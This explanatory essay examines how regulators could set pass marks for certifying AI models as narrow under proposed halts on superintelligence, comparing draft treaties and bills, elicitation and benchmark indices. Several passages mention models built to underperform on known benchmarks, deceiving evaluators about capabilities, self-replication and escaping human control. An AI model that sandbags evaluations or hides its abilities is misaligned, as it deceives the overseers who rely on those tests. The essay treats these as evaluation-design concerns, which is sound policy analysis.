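# Setting pass-fail thresholds for certifying an AI model as narrow

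## What a narrow-AI certificate is and what its pass mark decides

A narrow-AI certificate is an official decision that an AI model's useful ability is confined to one field, such as protein design or weather forecasting. It allows the developer to train or use the model while the law bans or pauses more general ones. It might be a licence, an authorisation for a single training run or an entry on a public list. The idea comes from the debate over halting the most powerful AI. A halt that spares narrow models needs a narrow-AI exemption, and someone has to decide which models qualify. The pass mark sets how much ability outside its field a model may show and still get the certificate.

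### Why a halt needs an exemption

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to stop the race towards superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody knows how to align such a system with human values, that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that the world should therefore wait, possibly for decades, before building one. They would stop progress some way short of superintelligence, before anyone builds a system that matches people in every cognitive domain and can automate AI research.

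That argument is mostly about breadth. It gives little reason to fear a model that can only forecast rain. But breadth is hard to judge before a model exists, so the draft restricts training FLOP, the number of arithmetic steps used in training, which inspectors can count. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce this because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit.

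Three times 10^24 arithmetic operations count the same whether a model is trained on protein sequences or on the text of the internet. The treaty is meant to limit generality (how many kinds of task a model can do outside its declared field, and how well), but it restricts size, so it also covers models that are large but narrow. The certificate exists for those models, and a weather model below 10^22 FLOP would never need one.

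Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", a loss that is central to opponents' case against a ban. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, responded to an American bill by arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Exempting narrow models answers only part of this objection. It might save a protein model or a tumour detector, but ITIF's complaint is about capable AI in general, and much of the productivity growth it describes would presumably come from the general models that a halt is meant to stop.

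### What three draft texts offer

None of the three texts below has the force of law, and they treat narrow models quite differently.

The MIRI draft has the most explicit exemption. Article IV, paragraph 4 lets a technical body authorise carve-outs for activities such as medical technology and self-driving, even for training runs above the 10^24 threshold. The paragraph names fields, but the draft gives no test for "narrow". Suppose a developer trains a very large model on medical records, medical papers, and the enormous body of ordinary text that helps a model read medical papers well. At some point the result is a general model labelled as medical, and the draft contains no score or limit that the technical body could use to tell when that has happened.

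The American text is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary mentions no exemption for narrow models, but Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause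 all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The first definition excludes narrow models because it requires a broad range of domains, but the bill's list of "precursor" traits can cover them. An opinion piece in Reason, an American libertarian magazine, quotes the bill as defining a precursor trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The six include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. None of these descriptions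 requires breadth, so a program that did nothing except break into computer networks would display a forbidden trait despite being very narrow. The Reason piece objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, because the sponsors' own press release says today's models have two of the traits. That objection looks right on the wording the piece quotes.

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted for the British Parliament, also works from a list. It names four precursor skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring financial resources and developing high-risk technology. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions for developers of AI systems to avoid material improvements in those skills. The bill's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a weather model, and neither its prohibitions nor its rules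 on precautions exempt narrow systems. Someone who deliberately sets out to improve a precursor skill cannot argue in defence that the work was meant to bring benefits or was "an adjunct to research for other purposes".

A proportionality clause would give narrow developers some relief by requiring the burden on each developer to match the risk that their work will improve a precursor skill. That burden might be almost nothing for the developer of a weather-forecasting model, but it would be greater for the developer of a chip-design model. The bill makes it a crime to work deliberately towards automated AI research, which it defines to include the design of specialised AI hardware by AI systems with material autonomy. The developer of a model that only lays out AI chips could therefore be prosecuted.

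The MIRI draft exempts models based on their field, while the American and British drafts forbid models with certain abilities. A regulator using the MIRI draft would have to find out whether a medical model was still limited to medicine. Under either of the other drafts, the regulator would check whether the model had a forbidden ability, and its field would hardly matter. Neither approach sets a limit on general ability.

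### The parts of a pass mark

In a hypothetical case, a company declares biology as the field of its protein-design model. The training run exceeds 10^24 FLOP, so the model is illegal without a certificate. Examiners test it on questions from outside biology, and it answers 35% of them correctly. The best general model at the time answers 90% correctly.

Whether the protein model passes depends first on what the examiners measured. Its 35% is an average, and quite different models can share it. Suppose the test covers ten subjects in equal parts. A model could average 35% by scoring 35% in every subject, or by scoring 30% in nine and 80% in computer programming. A regulator worried about automated AI research would want to know that the second model is fairly good at programming.

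The form of the questions also affects the result, because a model that knows nothing will get 25% by guessing if each question offers four possible answers. A score of 35% then corresponds to knowing about 13% of the answers, because 13% plus a quarter of the remaining 87% comes to 35%. Likewise, the general model's 90% corresponds to knowing about 87%. The protein model therefore has 39% of the general model's ability on the raw scores, but 15% after correcting for guessing. An examiner who certifies models with up to a third of the best model's ability would refuse it on the raw scores and pass it on the corrected ones. Open-ended questions mostly avoid this problem, so a score of 35% on them needs no correction.

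The next choice is the ceiling, the highest measured ability outside the declared field at which a model still passes. The protein model gets its certificate if the ceiling is 40% but not if it is 30%. A regulator would presumably want the ceiling some way below the level of ability thought to be dangerous, with the gap between them serving as a safety margin. But nobody can measure that margin without knowing where the danger starts. Scher and colleagues choose a low FLOP line because, as they admit, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. Someone choosing a test score would face much the same problem, and would also find it hard to infer from a quiz percentage what a model might do in the world.

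Even when the score and the ceiling are agreed, examiners need a rule for who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the ceiling is 40% and the test is too coarse to distinguish a true ability of 35% from one of 42%. The examiners refuse the certificate if the developer must show that the model is narrow, but grant it if they themselves must show that it is general. The British bill's criminal provisions lean towards putting the burden on the developer. Where someone's work has produced a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court presumes a substantial risk that it could lead to superintelligence. The bill leaves an expert in evaluating AI to judge what counts as "material", and treats numerical thresholds as evidence only.

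The rule also has to specify when the decision is made. Under the MIRI carve-out, a developer needs authorisation before a training run begins, when there is no finished model to test. At that stage a pass mark can apply only to a forecast, perhaps one based on a smaller version of the same model. According to Roll Call, the American bill would require companies to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. The finished model can be tested for final approval, but by then the company has already spent the money to build it. If the model displays a precursor trait, the company may not lawfully even possess it.

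### An exam that a model passes by doing badly

A narrow-AI certificate sets a maximum on ability, whereas most exams set a minimum, and this affects how strong the evidence from a test is. In a driving test, for example, the candidate has to show ability, and an examiner who sees a car parked neatly has good evidence that the candidate can park.

Unless it was a lucky guess, a right answer shows that a model can answer the question, but a wrong answer shows only that it failed on this occasion, with these instructions and tools. The protein model's 35% is therefore best read as a lower limit on its ability outside biology. The certificate needs an upper limit, which wrong answers alone can't establish, but examiners can try hard to raise the score and see where it stops. Testers call this elicitation, and it involves varying the prompts, supplying tools such as a calculator or a search engine,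 or giving the model some extra training. If weeks of determined effort raise the protein model's score from 35% to 37%, then 40% starts to look like a believable upper limit. If two days of extra training on general text raise it to 55%, the original score reflected how the examiners had asked more than what the model could do.

The certificate rule therefore has to state which score counts. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence includes systems that someone could easily modify to show the relevant abilities. If a regulator applied the same principle to the certificate, the protein model's score would be 55%, and it would fail at a ceiling of 40%. A regulator who tested models only as delivered would pass it. Under the first approach, the result can depend on what counts as easy modification. Two days of training might count, and six months on a thousand chips probably would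 not, but many cases fall between them.

Another problem is that a company seeking a narrow-AI certificate gains from a low score, while a company selling a general model wants the highest score it can honestly report and will put its best engineers on the job. The certificate seeker can get a low score without cheating. It can leave the prompts plain and the tools switched off, and spend its effort on biology, which is what its customers pay for. ControlAI's bill sets a prison term of up to two years for giving false or misleading information under its monitoring and precaution rules to conceal something relevant. A penalty like that might deter a company from forging a result, but it would have much less effect on one that put little effort into the test and reported the outcome truthfully. There is therefore a strong case for giving the job of elicitation to someone with no stake in a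 low score.

### Absolute or pegged, fixed or revised

Arguments about where to set the ceiling often conflate two choices. The first is whether the threshold is absolute or frontier-pegged. An absolute threshold, such as a score, a human level or a named ability, is defined without reference to other current models. A frontier-pegged threshold is defined relative to the most capable models of the day. The second choice is whether anyone may change the rule later. A fixed rule stays as first written, while a revised rule changes on a schedule, after some trigger or by decision. Both absolute and frontier-pegged thresholds can have fixed or revised rules, as the protein model's test shows.

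| | Fixed: the rule stays as first written | Revised: a regulator can change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute** | A model passes at 40% or below. The figure is still 40% in ten years. | A model passes at 40% or below this year. After a review the regulator may write 30% or 50% instead. |
| **Frontier-pegged** | A model passes at half the best general model's score or below. That is 45% today, and 48% if the best score rises from 90% to 96%. | A model passes at half the best score or below this year. The regulator may later change the half to a third, which lowers today's ceiling from 45% to 30%. |

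The confusion arises because the ceiling can move in three of the four boxes. Under a fixed peg, it moves automatically when a company releases a better general model. Under a revised absolute line, it moves only when an official acts. People who say they want a line that "keeps up" could mean either one, and the two can give opposite results. If general models improve and turn out to be more dangerous than expected, the ceiling rises under a fixed peg, while a regulator who can revise an absolute line might well lower it.

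The 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft is absolute, though the parties could revise it. The first American definition of superintelligence is also absolute because it refers to human performance. The British test of a "material improvement" is harder to place. It belongs in the top row because it makes no comparison with the best current models, but it measures an increase in a skill and sets no level. A developer could start from a system that was already very good at hacking, barely improve that skill, and still comply.

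### The two errors, and a danger outside both

A false certificate is one issued to a model that is general enough to fall under the ban, and a wrongful block is a refusal to certify a model that is narrow. The protein model's score of 35% could lead to either mistake. If the score reflects scattered facts picked up from the text around protein papers, and the model can do nothing useful with them, a ceiling of 30% produces a wrongful block. But if the 35% hides the 80% in programming, and a little extra training would enable the model to do the work of an AI research engineer, a ceiling of 40% produces a false certificate.

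If the maximum score allowed for certification is lowered, fewer general models pass as narrow, but more harmless narrow models fail. Only a better test reduces both errors at once. The right threshold therefore depends on how serious each error is, and the two are unlikely to be equally serious.

Both definitions depend on the words "in fact", which require a standard of narrowness independent of the test. The MIRI draft does not supply one. If its technical body rejected the protein model, the company could complain that the decision was harsh but would struggle to show that it was mistaken, because the draft does not define what a correct decision would be.

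A narrow model can still be dangerous, so some harm can occur without either error. Software that designs useful proteins may also be able to design toxic ones, and it needs no ability outside biology to do so. If a customer used a certified protein model to make a toxin, the certificate would still be correct, because the examiners were asked only whether the model was general.

The two bills treat this case differently. The American trait, in Roll Call's account, is the capacity to "uplift" weapons design, which on an ordinary reading includes helping a human expert. The British skill of developing high-risk technology also includes chemical and biological weapons, but it applies only if the system can do the work independently, without meaningful human direction over the material steps. A protein model that needs a biologist to choose each target would probably meet the American definition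 but not ControlAI's. To catch it reliably, a regulator would need a second test that measures weapons-related ability within the declared field and has its own ceiling. The protein model's 35% would not affect the result of that test.

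## The case for a fixed ceiling on absolute capability

A program that can break into a hospital's computers endangers the hospital whether it is the best hacking program in the world or the fortieth best. Supporters of a fixed ceiling argue from cases like this that harm depends on what a model can do, and that a regulator can infer very little about this from the model's rank. They conclude that the regulator should set a limit on ability outside the declared field, refuse to certify any model above it, and keep the limit unchanged when better general models appear.

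However, the damage also depends on how well the hospital defends itself. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on how regulators can use limits on computing power, point out that a given capability level may become less risky as society gets better at managing it. But releasing a better general model doesn't by itself patch any hospital's software. Better defences might justify changing the ceiling after somebody has checked that they exist, but they are a weak reason to let it rise automatically with the frontier.

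### Why treaties use numbers

Scher and colleagues defend numerical limits by arguing that they are common in international agreements and prevent disputes over what words mean. If a treaty banned models with "strong general abilities", each government would presumably interpret "strong" in a way that excluded its own models.

The main precedent cited for a fixed ceiling is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons to hinder the development of ever larger warheads for destroying cities. Another is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the displacement of warships and obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. It is relevant to a halt because states accepted a ceiling below what they already owned. The START treaty of 1991 did the same for nuclear arsenals, and each side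 had to phase out more than four thousand warheads.

None of these limits required either side to know the other's best weapon. If the 1974 treaty had capped tests at half the yield of the largest existing warhead, each government would have had to reveal its largest warhead or trust the other's account of it. A certificate pegged to the frontier has the same problem if a company or a state keeps its strongest model secret, whereas a fixed ceiling requires inspectors to examine only the model being certified. In the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval at the training site before any run above 10^22 FLOP begins. Two inspectors who distrust each other could run the same test separately and compare their results with the same fixed number.

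The precedents are less helpful on measurement, because tons and kilotons are physical quantities and a model's ability outside biology is not. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect, which suggests that negotiators set limits they can check. A fixed ceiling on ability would be as easy to verify as a tonnage limit only if both sides had already agreed on the test, the tools and the amount of elicitation.

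A fixed ceiling also stays where it is until someone deliberately raises it. The MIRI draft lets its technical body change the FLOP limits, but the United States and China can each veto a change. The body's director-general can make an urgent change alone if waiting would pose a security risk, but that change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it. An official who wanted a laxer limit would have to propose and defend it.

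*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, advises developers and governments on where to set limits for the most capable models. It warns against judging a new model only by comparison with models already available, because of a "slippery slope" in which each release might add only a little risk to the last one while the total grows exponentially. The warning is mainly about models whose weights anyone can download, since a developer can't recall those, but the reasoning applies to any ceiling set relative to the latest release.

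### Limiting ability when only arithmetic is countable

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues set a fixed limit on training in FLOP. They say they would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do, but they use FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate training compute in advance, and that an outsider, such as the company that supplies the chips, can verify it without learning trade secrets. A developer who uses less compute to avoid a threshold will also generally get a weaker model. Capability tests track risk more closely, but they are difficult to run well, easier to game and can't be run until the model exists. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the result a great deal. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as an initial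 filter, and capability tests to help decide what to do with the models it flags.

A narrow-AI certificate almost has to use training compute to select models for examination and ability to decide whether they pass. The protein model is being examined because its training exceeds 10^24 FLOP, but that figure can't show whether the model is narrow, so the ceiling has to be on ability. An ability ceiling also avoids one weakness of a fixed FLOP limit, which admits more capable models as training methods improve.

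The MIRI draft offers a partial solution to the problem of timing. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model from any run it monitors, and order a pause if they show worrying abilities. If exempt runs came under the same oversight, the body could authorise the protein model provisionally and test it after a tenth of the training, then again at intervals. A company whose model had crossed the ceiling by the first test would lose a tenth of its training budget instead of all of it.

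Pretraining loss, another number available before a model is finished, measures how well a raw language model compresses text. Lower loss means a better model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. An examiner might use a protein model's loss on ordinary prose as a hint that it had absorbed a lot of general text, but would still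 have to test what the finished model could do.

### Four ways to write the ceiling

The most direct way to word the ceiling is as a maximum score in each field outside the declared one, for example "no more than 30% in any subject except biology". This requires a list of subjects and a decision about where biology ends. A model that designs proteins has to know a good deal of organic chemistry. If chemistry counts as an outside subject, a narrow protein model may fail, but if it counts as part of biology, the ceiling places no limit on ability in a subject that matters for chemical weapons.

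The questions also have to stay secret. Heim and Koessler warn that a company can design a model to do badly on a known benchmark (a standard set of test questions) while keeping the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Rephrasing the questions might expose some of these models, because a model trained to fail particular questions may still answer close variants correctly.

A regulator could instead set the ceiling at the level of a human novice, graduate or expert. Ministers would understand it, and it doesn't depend on any AI model. But examiners would need to measure that level by giving the same test to real novices and graduates, and decide how long the participants get and whether they may search the internet.

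Models also combine abilities differently from people. In *A Definition of AGI*, which proposes a way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) observe that current systems are narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks. A model might recall chemistry like an expert but plan an experiment like a novice, so a regulator would have to apply "graduate level" to each ability separately.

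A third way to word the ceiling is to name a reference model. In 2023 an open letter called on laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". This is an absolute threshold because GPT-4's capability stays fixed as newer models improve. This wording is attractive because people have already used the reference model and seen what happened. Scher and colleagues similarly look to existing systems for an amount of computing that appears safe.

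To apply such a ceiling, a regulator would need a preserved copy of the model, a rule about which tools it may use, and a definition of "more powerful". The definition can determine whether a new model passes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models on a common scale where the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4o-mini, a later and much smaller model, scores 1.66. The distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.05. On this scale GPT-4o-mini would exceed a ceiling set at GPT-4, though few people would have called it a dangerous advance. A narrow-AI certificate would also need different wording, perhaps "no better than GPT-4 in any subject outside biology". That limit seems generous, given that GPT-4 was a general model.

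The last option is a list of forbidden abilities, as in the American and British bills. Raman and colleagues offer a longer list. A model crosses one of their thresholds if it can copy itself, or if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities. It also does so if it is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals to someone planning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.

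Each entry needs its own test. For weapons, Raman and colleagues suggest studies comparing how well people do with and without the model. "Substantially" also needs a definition, and they say only that the increase must be more than detectable. The internet of 2036 will presumably contain more about toxins than the internet of 2026, so a model could become legal because the comparison had changed. Keeping the line fixed would require preserving the old sources.

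A list of abilities catches some models that a test of breadth would miss. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen, or to run sophisticated attacks on power grids, could arrive before artificial general intelligence. But a list alone would pass a broad model that had none of the listed abilities. A regulator who wants to limit generality would therefore also need one of the other wordings.

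### Why a profile is safer than an average

A score or a human level can apply to each field separately or to a single figure for the whole model. Hendrycks and colleagues provide both separate scores and a total. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide cognition into ten broad abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. Each ability contributes a tenth of the total. The table gives the share of available marks they awarded two OpenAI models.

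| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

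GPT-4 would qualify as narrow under a 30% ceiling on the total score, although it was one of the most general systems in the world when it was released. It scored 80% on general knowledge, but zeros in vision, hearing, reasoning and memory storage bring its total down to 27%. If the 30% ceiling applied to each ability instead, GPT-4 would exceed it on four abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total of 90% could hide a complete inability to form long-term memories, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. A certifier has the opposite concern, that a low average could hide a strength. A model with 80% in programming and 20% in each of nine other subjects would average 26% and pass a 30% ceiling.

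The remedy is to apply the ceiling to the model's best outside subject. This also removes the need to decide how to weight the subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their equal weights are one choice among many, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about general intelligence, argues that such discretionary choices should be disclosed. That paper also finds that the definition leaves open whether performance under prompting is enough, which again raises the problem of elicitation.

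Profiles have their own problems. A harmless model can fail on any of ten scores instead of just one. Each subject score is also an average, so it can obscure a high score in one part of the subject. If programming has five equal parts, a model with 80% in computer security and 10% in each of the others scores only 24% in programming. The ten headings in the table are also abilities, not fields of work. A protein model needs reasoning and working memory to do biology at all, so a regulator could borrow the idea of a profile from Hendrycks and colleagues but would need a different list of headings.

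### How the Epoch index reduces many tests to one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used alternative to a profile, rates general capability on a single scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes it, using the method that Ho and colleagues developed. The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who have taken different tests.

The idea is simple enough. If one pupil gets 70% on an easy exam and another gets 50% on a hard one, the percentages alone don't show who is better. But if enough other pupils have taken both exams, their results show how much harder the second one is. Ho and colleagues treat AI models as the pupils and benchmarks as the exams. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is then

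score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units below it should score 12%. A steeper slope makes the score change faster around the midpoint. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set the zero of the scale at the difficulty of one benchmark, because otherwise all the capabilities and difficulties could shift by the same amount without changing the predictions. Epoch AI has since rescaled the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

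A regulator's rule of "no certificate above 130" would be less exact than it looks, because the index is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and say it is "of course not the case". In their results, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that involves interpreting images. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the index in September 2026, at 166, and led on mathematics but not on software engineering.

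The more serious problem for certification is that, as Epoch AI acknowledges, highly specialised models may get a low index score despite being very capable in their own domain. A low score is right for a protein model whose only strength is proteins, but wrong for one that is also excellent at hacking. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber abilities, and a certifier could put a ceiling on each, which would amount to a short capability profile.

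The meaning of an index score of 130 isn't quite fixed either. Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody retests it, and the two reference scores may change as well. A legal ceiling would need a fixed set of benchmarks and a fixed calculation.

Item response theory offers supporters of a fixed ceiling a way to make a test most precise near that ceiling. Columbia University's *Item Response Theory*, an introduction to the method, explains that the information in a question depends on the chance of a right answer multiplied by the chance of a wrong one. The product is 0.25 when a model has an even chance of answering correctly, and about 0.05 when it is right 95% of the time. A test writer who knows where the ceiling is can therefore choose questions that a borderline model has about an even chance of getting right. *A benchmark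 is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly explains that a test of 1,000 questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive near that level and nearly useless elsewhere. This is acceptable for certification, which only has to determine whether a model is above or below the ceiling.

### Choosing the number and leaving a margin

Raman and colleagues advise setting thresholds well below the level of ability that would be intolerable, to allow for uncertainty about the risk, abilities that testing fails to bring out, and safeguards that users can bypass or remove. For models whose weights the developer intends to release, they suggest a threshold well below human expert level, for example halfway to it. They apply the same reasoning to self-replication, where the threshold should come several levels before the model can copy itself. This advice concerns dangerous abilities in powerful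 models, but it carries over easily to a ceiling on generality.

Suppose human experts average 60% on the examiners' open-ended questions in their own subjects, and the regulator regards an expert-level generalist as dangerous. A ceiling set at half the expert average would be 30%. The protein model scores 35% outside biology, so it fails, and it would still fail if a better general model came out.

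A ceiling on each subject gives the same verdict and also shows which subjects the model failed. If the model scores 35% in all ten subjects, it fails every one of them. If it scores 30% in nine and 80% in programming, it fails only in programming, and the company knows what to fix. It might retrain the model without computer code and apply again. The model that scores 35% throughout is harder to fix and may be harmless, but setting the ceiling with a margin means refusing it anyway.

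Guessing matters more at a low ceiling. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows only about 7% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 30% on average. A regulator who applied the 30% ceiling to such a test would be requiring models to know almost none of the answers.

"Halfway" is also ambiguous. It could mean half the expert's score, as above, or the midpoint between a novice and an expert, which would be 40% if novices score 20%. With a ceiling of 40%, the protein model passes. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. If so, a model with half the expert's score may be much more or much less than half as capable. This weakens any claim about the size of the safety margin more than it weakens the ceiling itself, because we can tell that 35%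 is above 30% even if each point doesn't represent the same amount of capability.

### Whether an arbitrary number can still work

One objection is that 30% is arbitrary. Nothing changes in a model between 29% and 31%, and a different group of experts might have set the ceiling at 25% or 40%.

The exact ceiling is arbitrary, as was the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. A bomb of 149 kilotons destroys a city about as thoroughly as one of 151. Seismic estimates of a test's size were uncertain, so the two governments could still disagree about whether a test had exceeded the limit, but they didn't have to argue about what the limit was. Suppose one government prefers a ceiling of 25% and the other 40%, but each would accept any figure in between rather than have no agreement. If they agree on 30%, both will regard certifying a model at 35% as a breach. If they instead agree on "limited general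 ability", the second government could certify that model in good faith, and the first would have reason to suspect cheating.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, apply similar reasoning to a related problem. They want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, so they need a rule for which work counts. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect rule, and ask for one that reasonable experts would apply the same way even if they disagreed about how much a particular activity advances AI. They also want the rule to still work if companies relabel what they do, and they would rather count harmless work as dangerous than dangerous work as harmless.

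They point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. The equivalent here is a ceiling of zero, which would be easy to enforce but would abolish the exemption. The ceiling therefore has to be high enough for a useful medical or protein model to pass and low enough to exclude a dangerous general-purpose model. Within that range, agreeing on a number probably matters more than setting it precisely, and Raman and colleagues likewise ask for thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

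The reply fails if the number lies outside the range. If a model at 20% could already do serious harm with the right tools, two governments that agreed on 30% would both have set the ceiling too high, and the stability that made the line attractive would make the mistake harder to correct. Raman and colleagues want conservative thresholds that are flexible enough to evolve as assessments improve. Their advice supports an absolute ceiling much more strongly if the ceiling can be revised.

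## The case for a ceiling set relative to the current frontier

The protein model scores 35% outside biology, so it fails under a ceiling fixed at 30%, even once anyone can rent a general model that scores 90% on the same questions. Supporters of a frontier-pegged ceiling think that failing it then deprives biologists of a useful tool and protects nobody, because a person who wants help with a crime can get much better help elsewhere. They would set the ceiling relative to the most capable models of the day, perhaps at half the best score, so that it rises as those models improve.

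### What a weaker model adds

Their main argument concerns added risk, the harm a new model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. If the regulator certifies the protein model, a criminal who wants help breaking into a hospital's computers can choose between that model, which answers 35% of programming questions, and an existing one that answers 90%. Certifying the protein model therefore adds little to the hospital's risk. OpenAI took a similar view in 2025, when it reserved the right to relax some of its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

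Heim and Koessler also argue that models above the current frontier are the most important to regulate, because they may have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. They expect a threshold set out of caution to rise as people learn what models of a given strength can do. By this reasoning, a model at half the frontier score is fairly safe to certify because people have already had a chance to study stronger ones.

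The added-risk argument assumes that the criminal can use the stronger model for the same purpose. A company that rents out a general model can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Nobody can do either with a protein model whose weights are free to download, so its 35% might be the best help the criminal can get. This difference may not last long, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber abilities by six to seven months. Even so, the argument supports pegging the ceiling to the best downloadable model much better than pegging it to the best model overall. If the best downloadable model scored 64%, the ceiling would be 32%, and the protein model would fail.

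The argument also works better for crime than for loss of control. Scher and colleagues worry about systems that escape human control, and a second such system adds another chance of disaster, however strong the first one is. A model at half the frontier score may well be too weak to escape anyone's control, but that would be because of its absolute ability, so a regulator who relied on it would be using the argument for an absolute ceiling.

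Supporters also argue that defences adapt to the abilities of available models. A hospital that faces attackers with 90% models has to prepare for them, so an attacker with a 35% model faces defences built against a stronger one. Defenders can also use a new general model to find and fix weaknesses. Heim and Koessler leave open whether AI will help defence less than attack, equally or more. They add that the number of malicious actors may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

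One weakness of a pegged ceiling is that it rises on the day a company releases a better model, while hospitals may need months to respond. A regulator could allow for this by basing the ceiling on the best score from a year earlier. If the frontier was at 60% last year and is at 90% now, the ceiling would stay at 30% for now and the protein model would have to wait. The delay would also give researchers a year to study the stronger model before anyone relied on their experience of it.

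### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act already defines a category of capabilities relative to the frontier. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The Act has a separate test for whether a model is general-purpose. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but not this definition, according to the copy of *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which marks the changes.

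The definition gives no date. Heim and Koessler infer that it refers to a moving set of models, because legislators who meant a particular year's frontier would have named the year for legal certainty. However, Article 51 also sets a fixed threshold, presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission must amend this threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", according to *Article 51* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The EU therefore defines high-impact capabilities relative to the frontier, but relies on officials to update the compute threshold as the frontier moves.

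The Commission has been slow to update the AI Act's threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of late July.

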